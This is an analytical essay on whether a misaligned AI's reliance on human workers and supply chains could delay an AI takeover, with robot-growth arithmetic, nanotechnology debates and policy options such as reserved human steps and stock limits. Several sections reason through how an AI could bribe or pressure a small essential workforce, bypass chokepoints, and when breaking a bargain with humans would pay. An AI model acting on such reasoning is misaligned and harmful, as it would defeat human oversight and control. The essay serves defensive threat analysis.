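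They are right to trust this method less than the first. It uses wages to measure what a robot can produce, but wages depend on how scarce workers are, and millions of robots competing for the same jobs would drive down the value of each one's work. The $240,000 also depends on a robot that hardly ever stops. If robots spent a third of their time charging or under repair, and worked only as well as an average person, each would earn $80,000 a year. The simple payback time would rise from five months to 15, and the formula that includes the factories would give 3.5 years.

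A price in dollars also obscures the fixed-proportions problem, because the $100,000 a robot earns can buy a set of precision gears only if somebody has gears to sell. Davidson and Hadshar think resource shortages are unlikely to stop growth, because economies have usually found substitutes. Past interruptions support this view over several years, but much less over the few months of a single fast doubling.

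The note's main text gives a figure "on the order of a year", while its appendix, after allowing for real-world conditions, ends with "a few years". The note supports the longer figure with the history of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars, each of which doubled about every two years while demand was growing fast. The longer figure is easier to defend, and even three years would be much shorter than the present eight.

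### From 10,000 robots to 100 million

Suppose makers build 10,000 humanoids a year and output doubles every year. After 13 doublings, they are building 82 million a year and have built close to 100 million in total, the lower end of the range Lee had in mind. Nearly all of these robots are new, because each doubling adds about as many as all the earlier years together.

If output grows smoothly from q robots a year, with a doubling time of d years, the total built after t years is

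N = (q × d / ln 2) × (2^(t/d) − 1).

This table shows how long it takes to build 100 million, starting from 10,000 a year or from roughly the rate of 2026.

| Doubling time of yearly output | Starting at 10,000 a year | Starting at 50,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 1 year | 12.8 years | 10.4 years |
| 2 years | 23.5 years | 18.9 years |
| 8 years, the present rate for industrial robots | 78 years | 60 years |

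The doubling time matters much more than the starting number of robots. Starting with five times as many robots saves less than two and a half years if output doubles annually, but shortening the doubling time from two years to one saves more than eight years.

The timing also depends on how many robots an AI would need. Cotra spoke of millions. If makers started at 50,000 robots a year and doubled output annually, they would reach a total of five million in about six years. Two people who expected the same growth but had different targets in mind could therefore disagree by more than four years about when an AI would have enough robots.

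Output roughly tripled in 2026, but forecasters expect growth to slow. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, and Bank of America expects 1.2 million, up from its estimate of 90,000 for 2026. Both forecasts imply that output will double about every 13 months. Forecasts of this market have a poor record, with some too low and others too high. Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) predicted 38,000 shipments for 2030, a number makers passed in the first nine months of 2026, while Bank of America's 90,000 for 2026 looks much too high. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* expected logistics, manufacturing and the car industry to take 72 per cent of installations in 2027, which would require a very sudden change from their 2026 shares.

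Growth might also speed up. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate itself to double after the number of robots has doubled one to five times, because makers learn to build them more cheaply. They take this range from cost trends in other industries, since they found no trustworthy data for robots. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the first three take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the thirteenth takes about three weeks. All 13 take less than six years. But in this model robots could double any number of times within six years, which is impossible. Something the model leaves out, such as ore, energy or the time concrete takes to set, would have to slow growth.

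These figures don't measure how much robot production depends on people. Human workers build nearly all of today's humanoids, using parts from suppliers that already existed, which is one reason output can triple in a year. An industry could build 100 million robots this way and still be unable to make more without its human machinists.

### The last 1 per cent

Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99 per cent of a job, hire a person for the rest, and then expand the whole system. For example, a robot bolted to the floor would do the welding while a person brought the parts, or a truck would drive itself across the country and a person would unload it. People and robots would then remain complements for a long time, because neither could finish the work alone.

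Ekonomim, citing Nikkei Asia, reports that Toyota wants to put 400,000 humanoids into its factories from 2028. La Opinión's *Toyota planea sumar 400,000 robots a sus fábricas desde 2028* (2026), which relies on Reuters, says that most of the 400,000 would be conventional industrial machines and that Toyota has not approved a budget. The second account is more plausible because 400,000 humanoids would be about eight times the world's expected output for 2026. Toyota also wants robots to learn from its experienced workers and later teach new ones. The company presents this as cooperation between people and machines, but it would also put some of the workers' tacit knowledge into a form that an AI could use.

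Suppose a factory employs 1,000 people and automates 99 per cent of their work, leaving ten workers. If the factory cannot run without those ten, their refusal to work stops production as completely as a strike by all 1,000 would have. Each of them now accounts for a hundred times as much output. The check therefore doesn't weaken in proportion to the work automated, and can remain at nearly full strength until the last essential human step is automated.

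Automation may not reduce the number of people employed. If the company uses its savings to expand a hundredfold, it employs 1,000 people again, all doing jobs that robots can't do. Robots would then do 99 per cent of the work, but the industry would still depend on as many people as before.

The last workers' power depends on what they do. If painters stopped repainting a factory's roof, nobody would notice for years, but a robot line might stop the same day if nobody were there to clear jams. Lee's examples include climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. Such jobs vary from place to place and employ few people at each site, so companies have little data for training robots to do them and little profit to gain from automating them. These jobs, some of which are essential, may well be the last that robots take over.

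Cotra agreed that people would still be doing odd jobs in an almost automated economy, but she doubted that this would last. She expects general-purpose robots to learn new jobs by trial and error, in which case they might take over the last 1 per cent of the work soon after the first such robots arrive. If Lee is right, each percentage point could be harder to automate than the one before.

### Fewer people to win over

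As the workforce shrinks, an AI could also get the cooperation of the workers it needs more easily. Paying 20 million workers $1 million a year each would cost $20 trillion a year, which no company has. Paying 1,000 workers the same amount would cost $1 billion a year, which a successful software business could afford. The AI could also find out what each of the 1,000 wants or fears and talk to them every day.

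A small group is also less predictable. Suppose an AI needs 30 per cent of the specialists in some trade, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of giving in. Among 1,000 specialists, about 200 will give in, and the chance of getting 300 is practically zero. Among ten, the chance that at least three give in is about 32 per cent. The large group is safer here because the share expected to give in is below the share the AI needs. If each specialist had a 40 per cent chance of giving in, the AI would almost certainly get its 300 from the large group, and would succeed with the small one about 83 per cent of the time.

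How easily an AI could find workers also depends on whether the remaining jobs need experts. If it can talk anyone through the work by earpiece, one willing person in eight million worldwide would be enough to supply 1,000 workers. If the work requires years of experience with one kind of machine, the AI has to win over particular people. They could stop it by refusing, but it would know exactly whom to approach.

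A small workforce helps the defenders too. A government could pay 1,000 essential engineers well, watch for bribes and threats, and train backups. The engineers could also agree on a response much more easily than 20 million workers around the world. These advantages depend on someone knowing who the engineers are and why they matter before the AI makes them offers, and companies have no commercial reason to keep a list of these engineers.

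### Signs to watch

Cotra and Lee largely agreed on what evidence would change their minds. Cotra wanted to track the quality of robotic hands and the number of humanoid robots produced. She also asked whether anyone could build a great hand for $100 million. If so, the obstacle is cost, which usually falls with experience. If nobody could build one at any price, the obstacle is knowledge, and production trends would be little help in predicting when it will be overcome. She expected general-purpose robotic AI to improve noticeably within a couple of years, and said she would move her forecast for the robot route later if it stagnated.

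Lee would watch the number of humanoids, their abilities, and above all their price and how easily owners can repair them. He thinks humanoids are the warning sign because specialised machines will leave the remaining tasks to people. Cotra would count any automation, humanoid or not, as a warning sign if it takes over more of the work AI depends on.

| Sign | Late 2026 | Would favour ten years | Would favour fifty |
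|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids shipped per year | More than 50,000 expected | Doubles every year into the 2030s | Levels off once novelty buyers have theirs |
| Share going to factories and warehouses | About 18% | Most shipments, with repeat orders | Shows, research and guiding still dominate |
| Working time between repairs | Few independent figures | Months | Days |
| Hands | Worn out within a year in heavy use | Last for years and can handle cables | Little change |
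| People needed to run a chip plant | About 2,000 planned per plant in Arizona | Falls sharply at new plants | Stays level while output grows |
| People needed to keep AI running | Tens of millions, by Cotra's guess | Falls every year | Stays level or rises |

The last row is the hardest to fill in and the most informative, because all the others could shift towards supporting Cotra's view while a few thousand essential jobs still needed humans.

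Lee said that a rapid increase in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. The number did increase rapidly in 2026, but mostly outside industry. ITHome reports that AgiBot expected to have about 1,000 robots at the Chimelong theme parks by the end of the year, but these robots don't take over any of the work needed to keep an AI running.

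## Technologies that would need no industrial supply chain

The warning signs that Cotra and Lee named all concern robots or the automation of existing industry. None of them would change if an AI designed something closer to a living thing, which fed on sunlight, air and common minerals and copied itself. A shortage of magnets, gears or lithography machines would not stop an AI with such a technology. The No way round premise would then be false, even if robot factories still depended on humans for many steps.

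Technologies that need no industrial supply chain appeal to people who imagine a sudden takeover, because they would avoid the weaknesses of a robot army. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online essay, lists concealment and independence from people among the reasons writers bring in nanotechnology, meaning machines built with control over single molecules. People would see an ordinary robot industry growing and could attack it before the AI finished building it.

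### Living things as factories

In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares call trees "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood" (quoted in Lee's 2025 review for Understanding AI, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*). They infer that any intelligence with a deep enough grasp of biochemistry could build self-replicating factories for its own purposes.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, in the book's online supplement, gives the reasoning at more length. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and starts with algae, which can be as small as a thousandth of a millimetre across, run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day. Like all cells, they contain ribosomes, which read genetic instructions and link small molecules called amino acids into proteins. Ribosomes are much the same in bacteria, fruit flies and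 porcupines, and these creatures differ largely because their instructions do. So a general-purpose factory that copies itself already exists, and an AI would only have to write new instructions for it.

MIRI also argues that a designer could do much better than nature. Evolution works by small changes to designs that already function, so it can't scrap a bad one and start again. For example, the nerve that connects a giraffe's brain to its throat runs down the neck and back up, about fifteen feet in total. Proteins also hold their shape through forces far weaker than the bonds in diamond. Engineers have already built aircraft that carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds.

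The aircraft example supports MIRI's case less than it seems to, because aircraft outperform birds by using metals and fuels from an enormous supply chain, and they cannot reproduce. Lee used the same comparison against Cotra in Asterisk, noting that nobody is close to building a machine that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. He thought that enough clever AI would probably find some biological substitute for robots, but that this might require a new kind of technology and take decades.

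Cotra expects it to take much less time. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) quotes her as writing that a large population of superhuman AI agents would probably develop molecular nanotechnology within a year or two. She can imagine superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research that eventually produces small, self-replicating, partly biological machines.

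### Bacteria, flies and rats

In a Forethought paper, Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages of industrial growth, starting with AI-directed human labour, followed by robot factories and then nanotechnology. They argue that small things are quicker to build. A small object has more surface for its weight, so it can absorb material faster. Bacteria, for example, multiply faster than animals.

Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate how fast robots could ever double their numbers. Some bacteria double within hours, but Davidson and Hadshar think something so simple might not be able to build complicated machines. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days. Rats, a more cautious comparison, take about six weeks. They conclude that days or weeks is a reasonable lower limit for the doubling time of robots.

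Such speeds would greatly change the argument about time. Growing from one gram to a million tonnes takes 40 doublings. That would take 40 days at one doubling a day, about four and a half years at the rats' rate, and 40 years for robots that doubled once a year.

A rat colony doubles in six weeks only if it has plenty of food, which other organisms make. In the terms used for self-replicating factories, the rat has low closure because it depends on inputs it can't make itself. Algae make nearly everything they need from light, air, water and dissolved minerals, but they can't do a factory worker's tasks, such as repairing a pump. No known organism can do both, and even algae stop multiplying when they run out of light or phosphorus. Epoch AI accepts that fruit flies prove physical things can double very fast, but calls the analogy weak evidence about AI.

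Davidson and Hadshar expect nanotechnology to arrive only after robot factories, and they note that some research may not speed up until there is more physical infrastructure for experiments. If they are right about the order, chokepoints in robot production could still delay an AI's development of nanotechnology. Cotra's route skips the robot factories, so it is the more serious challenge to the chokepoint argument.

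### What Drexler and Smalley disputed

The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea of molecular assemblers in 1986. These hypothetical devices would guide chemical reactions by positioning reactive molecules precisely. The chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley thought they were physically impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces an exchange of letters between them.

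Smalley objected in 2001 that an assembler's fingers, being made of atoms, would be too fat for enough of them to fit around a reaction and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held. Drexler replied that assemblers, like enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) and ribosomes, would not need such fingers.

Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked how it would work without water. If the assembler needed water, he argued, it would share the limits of living things, which can't make steel, copper, aluminium or crystalline silicon. If it worked without water, he said, it would depend on a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries.

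Drexler answered that he was proposing a tiny factory, with no living cells or swarm of roaming robots. Conveyors and positioning arms would bring molecules together, and controlling their positions would prevent most unwanted reactions. He saw no reason why such a factory couldn't make metals and semiconductors without enzymes, as chemists already do. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that this method could reliably make very few products.

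According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in 2004 that he knew of no scientist who had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled chemistry needs water. Smalley's claim was too strong, since chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in solvents with hardly any water. But no one has built the factory Drexler proposed. A review by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether such manufacturing is feasible, how to develop it, or when it might arrive.

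*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of the field, rightly notes that Smalley's two original objections are about positioning molecules, not self-replication. Bacteria replicate, so self-replication is possible in principle. In his letters, Smalley also accepted part of the argument from biology when he agreed that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry.

His list of things biology can't make is a bigger problem for an AI, because it includes silicon, copper, steel and aluminium, which make up much of a data centre. Living machines might replace an AI's human workers but still leave it dependent on chips that wear out. The online essay on robotic infrastructure also says that an AI couldn't move its computation into living tissue. MIRI answers that proteins can help build things that aren't protein, such as bone, and that ribosomes could make tools which then make better tools.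 That may be right, but the AI would have to invent each new set of tools, and in the meantime it would have to rely on existing chips or keep the chip industry running.

### The laboratory has suppliers too

An AI that wanted to develop self-replicating machines would first need somewhere to test them. Biology laboratories buy purified enzymes, synthetic DNA, plastics, measuring instruments and spare parts, and people make and deliver nearly all of these. Cotra describes both humans and robots doing the laboratory work. The AI would therefore still depend on steps that only humans perform, but in research instead of robot production.

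These steps are weaker chokepoints than a lithography machine. Research uses small quantities, so a modest stockpile could last a long time, and thousands of laboratories buy similar goods for ordinary reasons. An AI would also need these goods only until the technology worked, whereas a robot industry needs gears every week. People would have to cut off the supply during development, when there might be little visible evidence of the project.

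The manufacture of synthetic DNA is the most likely place to intervene. The essay on robotic infrastructure suggests that shutting down the laboratories that make this DNA could hinder an AI that relied on nanotechnology. A shutdown would also halt much medical research, so governments would probably want strong evidence before ordering one.

### How much testing can intelligence replace?

Lee's main objection is that nobody can predict how the most complicated systems will behave without running experiments. He takes this from Yudkowsky and Soares's own argument that nobody can reliably predict an AI system's behavior, because engineers grow these systems by training and don't design them piece by piece. Yudkowsky and Soares say much the same of evolution, whose specific results "you can't predict" however clever you are. Yet their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would need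 less than a week to understand DNA well enough to design new life forms. Lee thinks living things are also too complex for anyone to understand fully, so even a superintelligence would have to run experiments, which are slow and often fail.

MIRI could reply that a designer only has to find one design that works, which could be a simple one, and doesn't have to predict everything an organism might do. The supplement points out that a thousand failed designs don't matter if the next one succeeds. This is a good reply if each failure takes little time and money. Engineers can grow AI systems partly because computers run an enormous number of training steps, and a test in a living cell takes much longer than one of those steps.

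A simple model separates the points in dispute. Suppose a project needs N rounds of experiment, and each round takes people h weeks of thinking and e weeks in the laboratory. An AI that thinks s times as fast finishes in

T = N × (h/s + e) weeks.

If a project took 100 rounds, each with four weeks of thinking and four weeks of testing, people would need 800 weeks, or about 15 years. MIRI expects superintelligent machines to think at least 10,000 times faster than people. At 10,000 times the speed, the thinking would take about four minutes a round, but the testing would still take 400 weeks, or nearly eight years, and even faster thinking would save almost no more time.

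MIRI's *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* accepts that waiting for results would become the bottleneck, but argues that intelligence can reduce the number and length of the tests. A better thinker might find the answer in old data, choose a faster test, run many tests at once, or build something that works whichever of its guesses is right. If this cut the project to ten one-week rounds, it would take ten weeks. The disagreement between Lee and MIRI is therefore about N and e.

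MIRI's examples support its position only partly. Astronomers did not test Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity on new data until the solar eclipse of 1919, but the theory already explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit, so careful thinkers had good reason to believe it sooner. However, planets follow a few laws very exactly, whereas cells have thousands of kinds of interacting parts. The Human Genome Project is more relevant. Its scientists kept finding faster methods and finished two years ahead of a 15-year schedule, which is impressive but far from finishing in weeks.

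AlphaFold 2 is a better example for both sides. In 2020, this Google DeepMind AI system largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape. It can predict in minutes or hours a structure that once took months or years of laboratory work to determine. But it learned from roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out over half a century, and it could replace new experiments because it had the results of so many old ones. An AI designing a machine unlike anything in nature would have far fewer results to learn from.

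### Designed viruses and a built cell

In August 2026, researchers from Stanford University and the Arc Institute published the first complete AI-designed genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), they built 285 of the designs, and 16 produced working viruses. In laboratory competition tests, some of the 16 outperformed a well-known natural virus at killing bacteria.

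Even a success rate as low as 5.6 per cent supports MIRI's point about running tests in parallel. If each new design independently had that chance of working, a batch of 52 would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one success. Larger systems would be much harder. If an organism needed ten new parts, each with the same independent chance of working, all ten would work together about once in three trillion attempts. The AI would have to test the parts separately and then fix the conflicts between them, which would take more rounds of testing.

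These viruses are also far from being factories. According to Financial Express' *Scientists design AI viruses unknown in nature*, the bacteria read the genomes and produced the viruses. The designs were variations on a known virus, and some had between 67 and 392 new mutations compared with the nearest natural strain, whose genome has about 5,400 letters. Ozkan (2026), in *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time*, reports that the researchers see their method as a foundation for designing larger genomes. A typical gut bacterium has a genome of nearly five million letters.

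Another result from 2026 is closer to a self-copying factory, although people designed it. Henderson (2026), in *This synthetic cell is a ‘meaningful’ step towards building life from scratch*, reports that a University of Minnesota team assembled an artificial cell, SpudCell, from non-living chemicals. It can grow, copy its genome and divide, and its daughter cells can repeat the cycle. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, who was not involved, said it allows a genuine engineering approach that was not possible before. This weakens Lee's argument a little, because someone who chooses every part of a cell has less to discover about it than someone who alters a natural one. But Saey (2026), in *No, the ‘first synthetic life’ isn’t alive*, calls SpudCell only a step towards synthetic life. Making it also still depends on a laboratory's suppliers for the prepared chemicals.

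Both results make it more plausible that a superintelligence could eventually design useful organisms, but they don't support the claim that it would need only a week, or even a year or two, to develop a machine that could replace an industry.

### A head start of a week or a decade

Lee says he might find it plausible that a superintelligence would gain a large enough lead to outsmart everyone if it could master DNA in a week. He expects instead that the first superhuman AI will be only slightly cleverer than the best people, and that rival companies will have similar systems within months. People could then ask other AIs for help. If a new technology takes five years to develop, the defenders have five years to use those AIs. His argument assumes that the other AIs are on the defenders' side.

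MIRI calls its view of nanotechnology a best guess and says the book's case doesn't depend on it. The book's takeover story assumes no general ability to build things atom by atom. Showing that nanotechnology is centuries away would therefore rule out one way around the chokepoints, but not the use of human helpers or ordinary robots.

Epoch AI says that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become but very little about how difficult particular technologies are to develop. It proposes that researchers define one technology exactly, state what the AI can do, and estimate how long development would take. Such work can succeed, as when Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. But Epoch AI could think of only one public study of this kind, Damon Binder's design for a solar power system that might double in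 weeks. That design assumes an economy with plenty of robots.

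## Keeping some steps in human hands on purpose

Nobody knows whether machines will take five years or fifty to replace the human work that AI depends on. People could try to lengthen that period by keeping some steps of production for themselves, as dockworkers on the US East Coast have done by contract.

A rule that reserves work for people doesn't necessarily make a factory depend on them. Suppose the law requires an engineer to press a button before a chip plant starts each batch of wafers. If the machines would run without the button, an AI that had seized the plant could ignore the law and start batches without the engineer. The plant depends on the engineer only if nobody has automated the engineer's step and automating it would take a long time. A useful rule therefore has to cover which machines companies install as well as whom they employ.

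### Four options

| Option | Premise it supports | Who would enforce it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve certain steps for people | Dependence and Duration | Unions through contracts, governments through licences | Higher wages and slower output |
| Limit stocks of critical parts | Interruption and No way round | Customs officers and auditors | More stoppages after earthquakes, strikes and embargoes |
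| Register large robot fleets and robot plants that run without people | Interruption | A national regulator, with sales records from parts makers | Inspections and the exposure of trade secrets |
| Agree in advance how to stop supply | Interruption | Governments, and suppliers under contract | Lost output after false alarms, and compensation |

Reserving a step for people is cheapest where people already do the work and one government has authority over it. A Dutch rule that only people may assemble and service EUV machines would bind ASML, the only company that makes them. The rule would cost ASML very little now, but later it would cost whatever the company could have saved through automation. A similar rule for assembling humanoid robots would work badly unless many countries adopted it, because the work would move to wherever the rule didn't apply. Ten essential workers can stop a factory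 as completely as 1,000 can, so companies could still automate most of the work. But enough people would have to hold the reserved jobs that an AI could not easily win them over.

A limit on stocks would make an interruption take effect sooner. The robot maker in the missing-gear example had 3,600 gears in store, enough for six weeks. If the law allowed only 1,200, a strike at the gear firm would stop the line after two weeks. But a storm that closed the roads for three weeks would stop it too, and the factory would make about 100 fewer robot arms. The limit would also have to cover finished arms, or the factory could store those instead of gears.

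Stock limits would do much less to stop an AI that runs on existing chips. If chips last six years on average, halving the AI's starting stock would shorten the time it could keep running by only about four years.

A register would help people notice a build-up of robots. Hendrycks and colleagues propose something similar for AI chips, to keep them away from terrorists and hostile states. They want governments to monitor shipments, track inventories, and verify that owners have retired old chips. Robot owners might not report honestly, so a regulator would need another source, such as sales records from the few firms that make precision gears. If a gear firm sold 60,000 gears in a year and the register showed 8,000 new arms with six gears each, 12,000 gears would be unaccounted for. They might be spares or be in 2,000 unregistered arms, and an inspector would know where to start looking.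 The register would not reveal the goals of the AI controlling the robots, and in the AI 2027 scenario people knew about the factories and approved of them.

An agreed stopping procedure would settle in advance what evidence triggers a halt, who orders it, who compensates the suppliers, and what has to happen before deliveries resume. This would help most with authority and losses, two of the four conditions for stopping in time. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that rival states tell each other clearly how they would escalate against a dangerous AI project. A supply procedure could escalate in stages too, starting with an inspection, then delaying deliveries, and stopping them only if the owner refused to cooperate.

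Practising a halt would be cheap while the humanoid robot industry is small. IDC put humanoid makers' revenue at $440 million in 2025. Even if that tripled in 2026 along with output, a month without sales would cost them about $110 million. Stopping the chip industry for a month would cost far more. One practice halt also would not show whether governments would order another when their own armed forces wanted the robots.

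All four options concern machines and their parts. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from one pathway, and that the others have to be examined separately. These measures would all be less effective against an AI that ruled through human helpers.

### What the dockworkers kept

In October 2024 the International Longshoremen's Association, a dockworkers' union, stopped container handling at ports from Maine to Texas for three days to demand higher pay and protection from automation. Members approved a six-year contract in February 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that it raises the top hourly wage from $39 to $63.

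The contract, published by the employers' group USMX, runs until 30 September 2030. Employers may not build fully automated terminals or handle containers with fully automated equipment, meaning equipment "devoid of human interaction". They may not remotely operate the cranes that load and unload ships. New cranes in the container yard may be remote-controlled, but each needs at least one operator while it is serving ships and trucks at the same time. Employers may not use automation, AI or quantum computing for clerical work. Union members also keep the work of repairing the cranes and other equipment they have traditionally maintained, and employers must train them if a new power source requires it.

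Much of this protection carried over from the previous contract, which already banned fully automated terminals and equipment, S&P Global (2023) reported. For semi-automated equipment, the old contract required both sides to agree on staffing and worker protections first, according to Fortune (2024). Under the new one, an arbitrator decides if they can't agree. The two sides have 120 days to negotiate locally, a joint committee has 30 days to settle what remains, and the case must go to arbitration within another 30. The arbitrator then has 30 days after the hearings to rule. An employer can therefore force a decision in about seven months plus the length of the hearings. The new contract bans full automation outright until 2030, but the union may only be able to delay lesser changes.

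The contract also contains a small stopping procedure of the kind that robot suppliers would need. The union can demand an audit of new technology by an outsider whom both sides choose. If the auditor finds a violation, the terminal pays $10,000 a day. If the terminal refuses to acknowledge the violation, the dockworkers may stop work. The fine alone is a weak deterrent, since it comes to $3.65 million a year, the basic wages of about 28 full-time workers at $63 an hour. A terminal that saved more than that through automation could keep paying the fine. The right to stop work is a more serious threat, but read literally, the contract lets an employer avoid a stoppage by admitting the violation and paying.

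The union soon had trouble enforcing the contract in Virginia. Virginia Mercury's *Labor union sues Port of Virginia CEO over alleged contract violations* (2025) reports the union's claim that semi-automated yard cranes began appearing at a Norfolk terminal in April 2025 without the required notice. The terminal's operator had signed the contract, but it replied that the state port authority was buying and installing the cranes. The authority had not signed, because Virginia law forbids state agencies to bargain with unions. The union sued the authority and its chief executive. Chirls's *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation* reports that a federal judge dismissed the case in February 2026 but left the union free to file again. A rule limiting robots could fail in a similar way if the company that promised to keep human workers was not the one that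 bought the machines.

The union's president, Harold Daggett, does not treat the matter as settled. In a speech reported in ILA's *With Labor Day Fast Approaching in September* (2026), he told delegates that "automation is around the corner" and that the contract was costing employers "a ton of money". He urged members to move more containers per hour to give employers less reason to replace them. The union therefore relies on making automation less profitable as well as on its power to strike.

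Dockworkers elsewhere have kept less of the work in human hands. Automated vehicles have eliminated hundreds of jobs at Californian ports, according to Fortune. In Australia, the port operator DP World plans to introduce automated trucks, and the dockworkers' union says this could threaten up to 1,000 jobs, about 60 per cent of the workforce. The Maritime Executive's *Australian Dockers Push Back on Automation and AI on the Waterfront* (2026) reports that the union can't legally strike until its contract expires in 2028 and has turned to advertising and lobbying instead.

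Critics say that keeping people in these jobs makes American ports slow. The Blaze Media opinion column *Why organized labor hates innovation* (2026) notes that only one American port, Philadelphia, ranked in the world's top 50 in a 2025 index of how quickly ports turn ships around. But the partly automated ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach must have missed the top 50 too, so a lack of automation can't be the whole explanation. Higher wages are a more certain cost, and shipping companies will probably pass some of it on to customers.

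The port contract shows that workers can keep some steps in human hands for years without anyone believing in an AI takeover. Tens of thousands of dockworkers acted together because they were worried about their jobs and pay. This is encouraging for the chokepoint argument, but the dockworkers had no reason to protect the steps that matter most to an AI. They also have to win the protection again in 2030, when machines may be much better at their jobs.

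### Paying to remove chokepoints

Governments worry more about too many chokepoints than too few, and they are spending heavily to remove them. In February 2026 the US Export-Import Bank announced Project Vault, a national reserve of critical minerals that EXIM (2026) describes as an independently governed public-private partnership. It starts with a $10 billion loan from the bank and $1.67 billion in private capital, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Launches $12 Billion Minerals Stockpile to Counter China* (2026).

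The Trump administration's $12 billion critical minerals reserve would hold roughly 60 days' supply, according to anonymous sources cited in 3DTested's *Trump administration plans $12bn critical minerals stockpile to offset China supply risk*. President Trump said the aim was to "ensure that American businesses and workers are never harmed by any shortages", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Trump Unveils $12 Billion Mineral Reserve With Record Ex-Im Loan* (2026). A government that wanted to keep chokepoints as a check on AI would instead need some shortages to cause harm.

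Congress had already allocated $7.5 billion for critical minerals, according to *Trump launches $12B minerals vault to cut China reliance*. Of that, $5 billion is for investing in supply chains, $2 billion for expanding the national stockpile by 2027, and $500 million for a Pentagon credit programme.

Other money goes directly to firms that could replace Chinese suppliers. The Pentagon has a $400 million stake in MP Materials, a magnet maker whose earnings the government also guarantees, according to Charles Pitts in a mining trade magazine. Reporter.gr's *ΗΠΑ* reports that the Pentagon is providing $620 million to the magnet maker Vulcan Elements and $80 million to ReElement, which purifies rare earths, while the Commerce Department is taking a $50 million stake in Vulcan. Vulcan and ReElement hope to produce up to 10,000 tonnes of magnet material a year. In June 2026 the Pentagon offered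 Phoenix Tailings a conditional $500 million loan towards a $1 billion rare-earth plant that should open in 2028, according to Investing News Network's *Strategic Capital Fuels $500M Rare Earth Refinery* (2026). The G7 countries have set a 60 per cent limit for 2030 on dependence on any one outside supplier, and want to lower it to 50 per cent as soon as possible.

The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion to subsidise chip manufacturing, including up to $6.6 billion for TSMC's plants in Arizona. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 is meant to raise €43 billion of public and private money. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend making advanced AI chips in the United States, because a conflict over Taiwan could cut off the supply.

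These programmes make sense as protection against rivals, but they weaken the chokepoint argument in two ways. Each new source adds a supplier that would have to refuse before a step stopped. Owners of new plants in rich countries also struggle to find workers, which Clara Collier gave in Asterisk as a reason why automating chip plants would pay. Subsidies for second sources may therefore hasten the end of human-only steps.

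The conflict is only partial, however. Project Vault stores raw materials, which a robot maker can't use until somebody turns them into magnets. New American and European plants for leading-edge chips still buy their EUV machines from ASML. A second source at home also gives a government a supplier it can order to stop, which it can't do with a foreign one.

Governments could reduce the conflict further by attaching conditions to the money. They could require a subsidised magnet plant to report large sales of magnets for robots, or let a reserve's managers refuse to supply unregistered robot factories. Carmakers would still be protected from a Chinese embargo, but an AI would find the reserve harder to use. None of the programmes described here is known to include such conditions, and they would work only while the officials in charge were willing to use them.

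### Leverage with an end date

Yamakawa writes that people may deliberately delay AI's self-sufficiency to keep their bargaining power. He warns that this could make relations more hostile if the AI is meant to preserve itself. He suggests that helping AI systems become self-sufficient might avoid the conflict. People might even want this, he adds, if they saw AI as humanity's successor or as a pioneer in space.

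That would be sensible if the AI were trustworthy but disastrous if it were misaligned, and people can't yet reliably tell which it is. Waiting gives researchers time to find out. But the AI's good behaviour during the wait would be weak evidence that it is trustworthy, because a misaligned AI that needed human workers would also have a reason to treat them well.

In *The Silicon Leash*, dnhkng proposes a bargain in which people commit in advance to let a superintelligence run the economy. The AI would get a working chip industry, and people would get a solution to mass unemployment. Soviet central planning failed because no office could gather what millions of people knew about their own work, but dnhkng thinks AI could do this, as Amazon's software already does for hundreds of millions of products.

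The essay also argues that people need the deal because a basic income would not save the chip industry. It estimates that annual spending on chips would fall from $656 billion in 2024 to $334 billion in 2035, barely above the $300 billion the industry needs. The calculation seems to contain a mistake. Companies cut $150 billion from an initial $350–400 billion, which should leave $200–250 billion, but the 2035 total includes only $150 billion from them. With the larger figure, the total would be about $384–434 billion, and people would need the deal less.

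A bigger problem is that the AI's dependence on people may end one day, even if it lasts for at least the 10 to 20 years that dnhkng expects. Suppose taking control would bring the AI a gain of G, and each year without human workers would cost it C. If it will need them for another D years, taking control now costs it C × D. It gains by breaking the bargain once

D < G / C.

If control is worth three times as much to the AI as a year of human work, the bargain fails three years before the dependence ends. If the AI also has a stockpile of parts that would last two years without people, it can break the bargain five years before the dependence ends. Limits on stockpiles would therefore help to keep a bargain going, as well as making an interruption take effect sooner.

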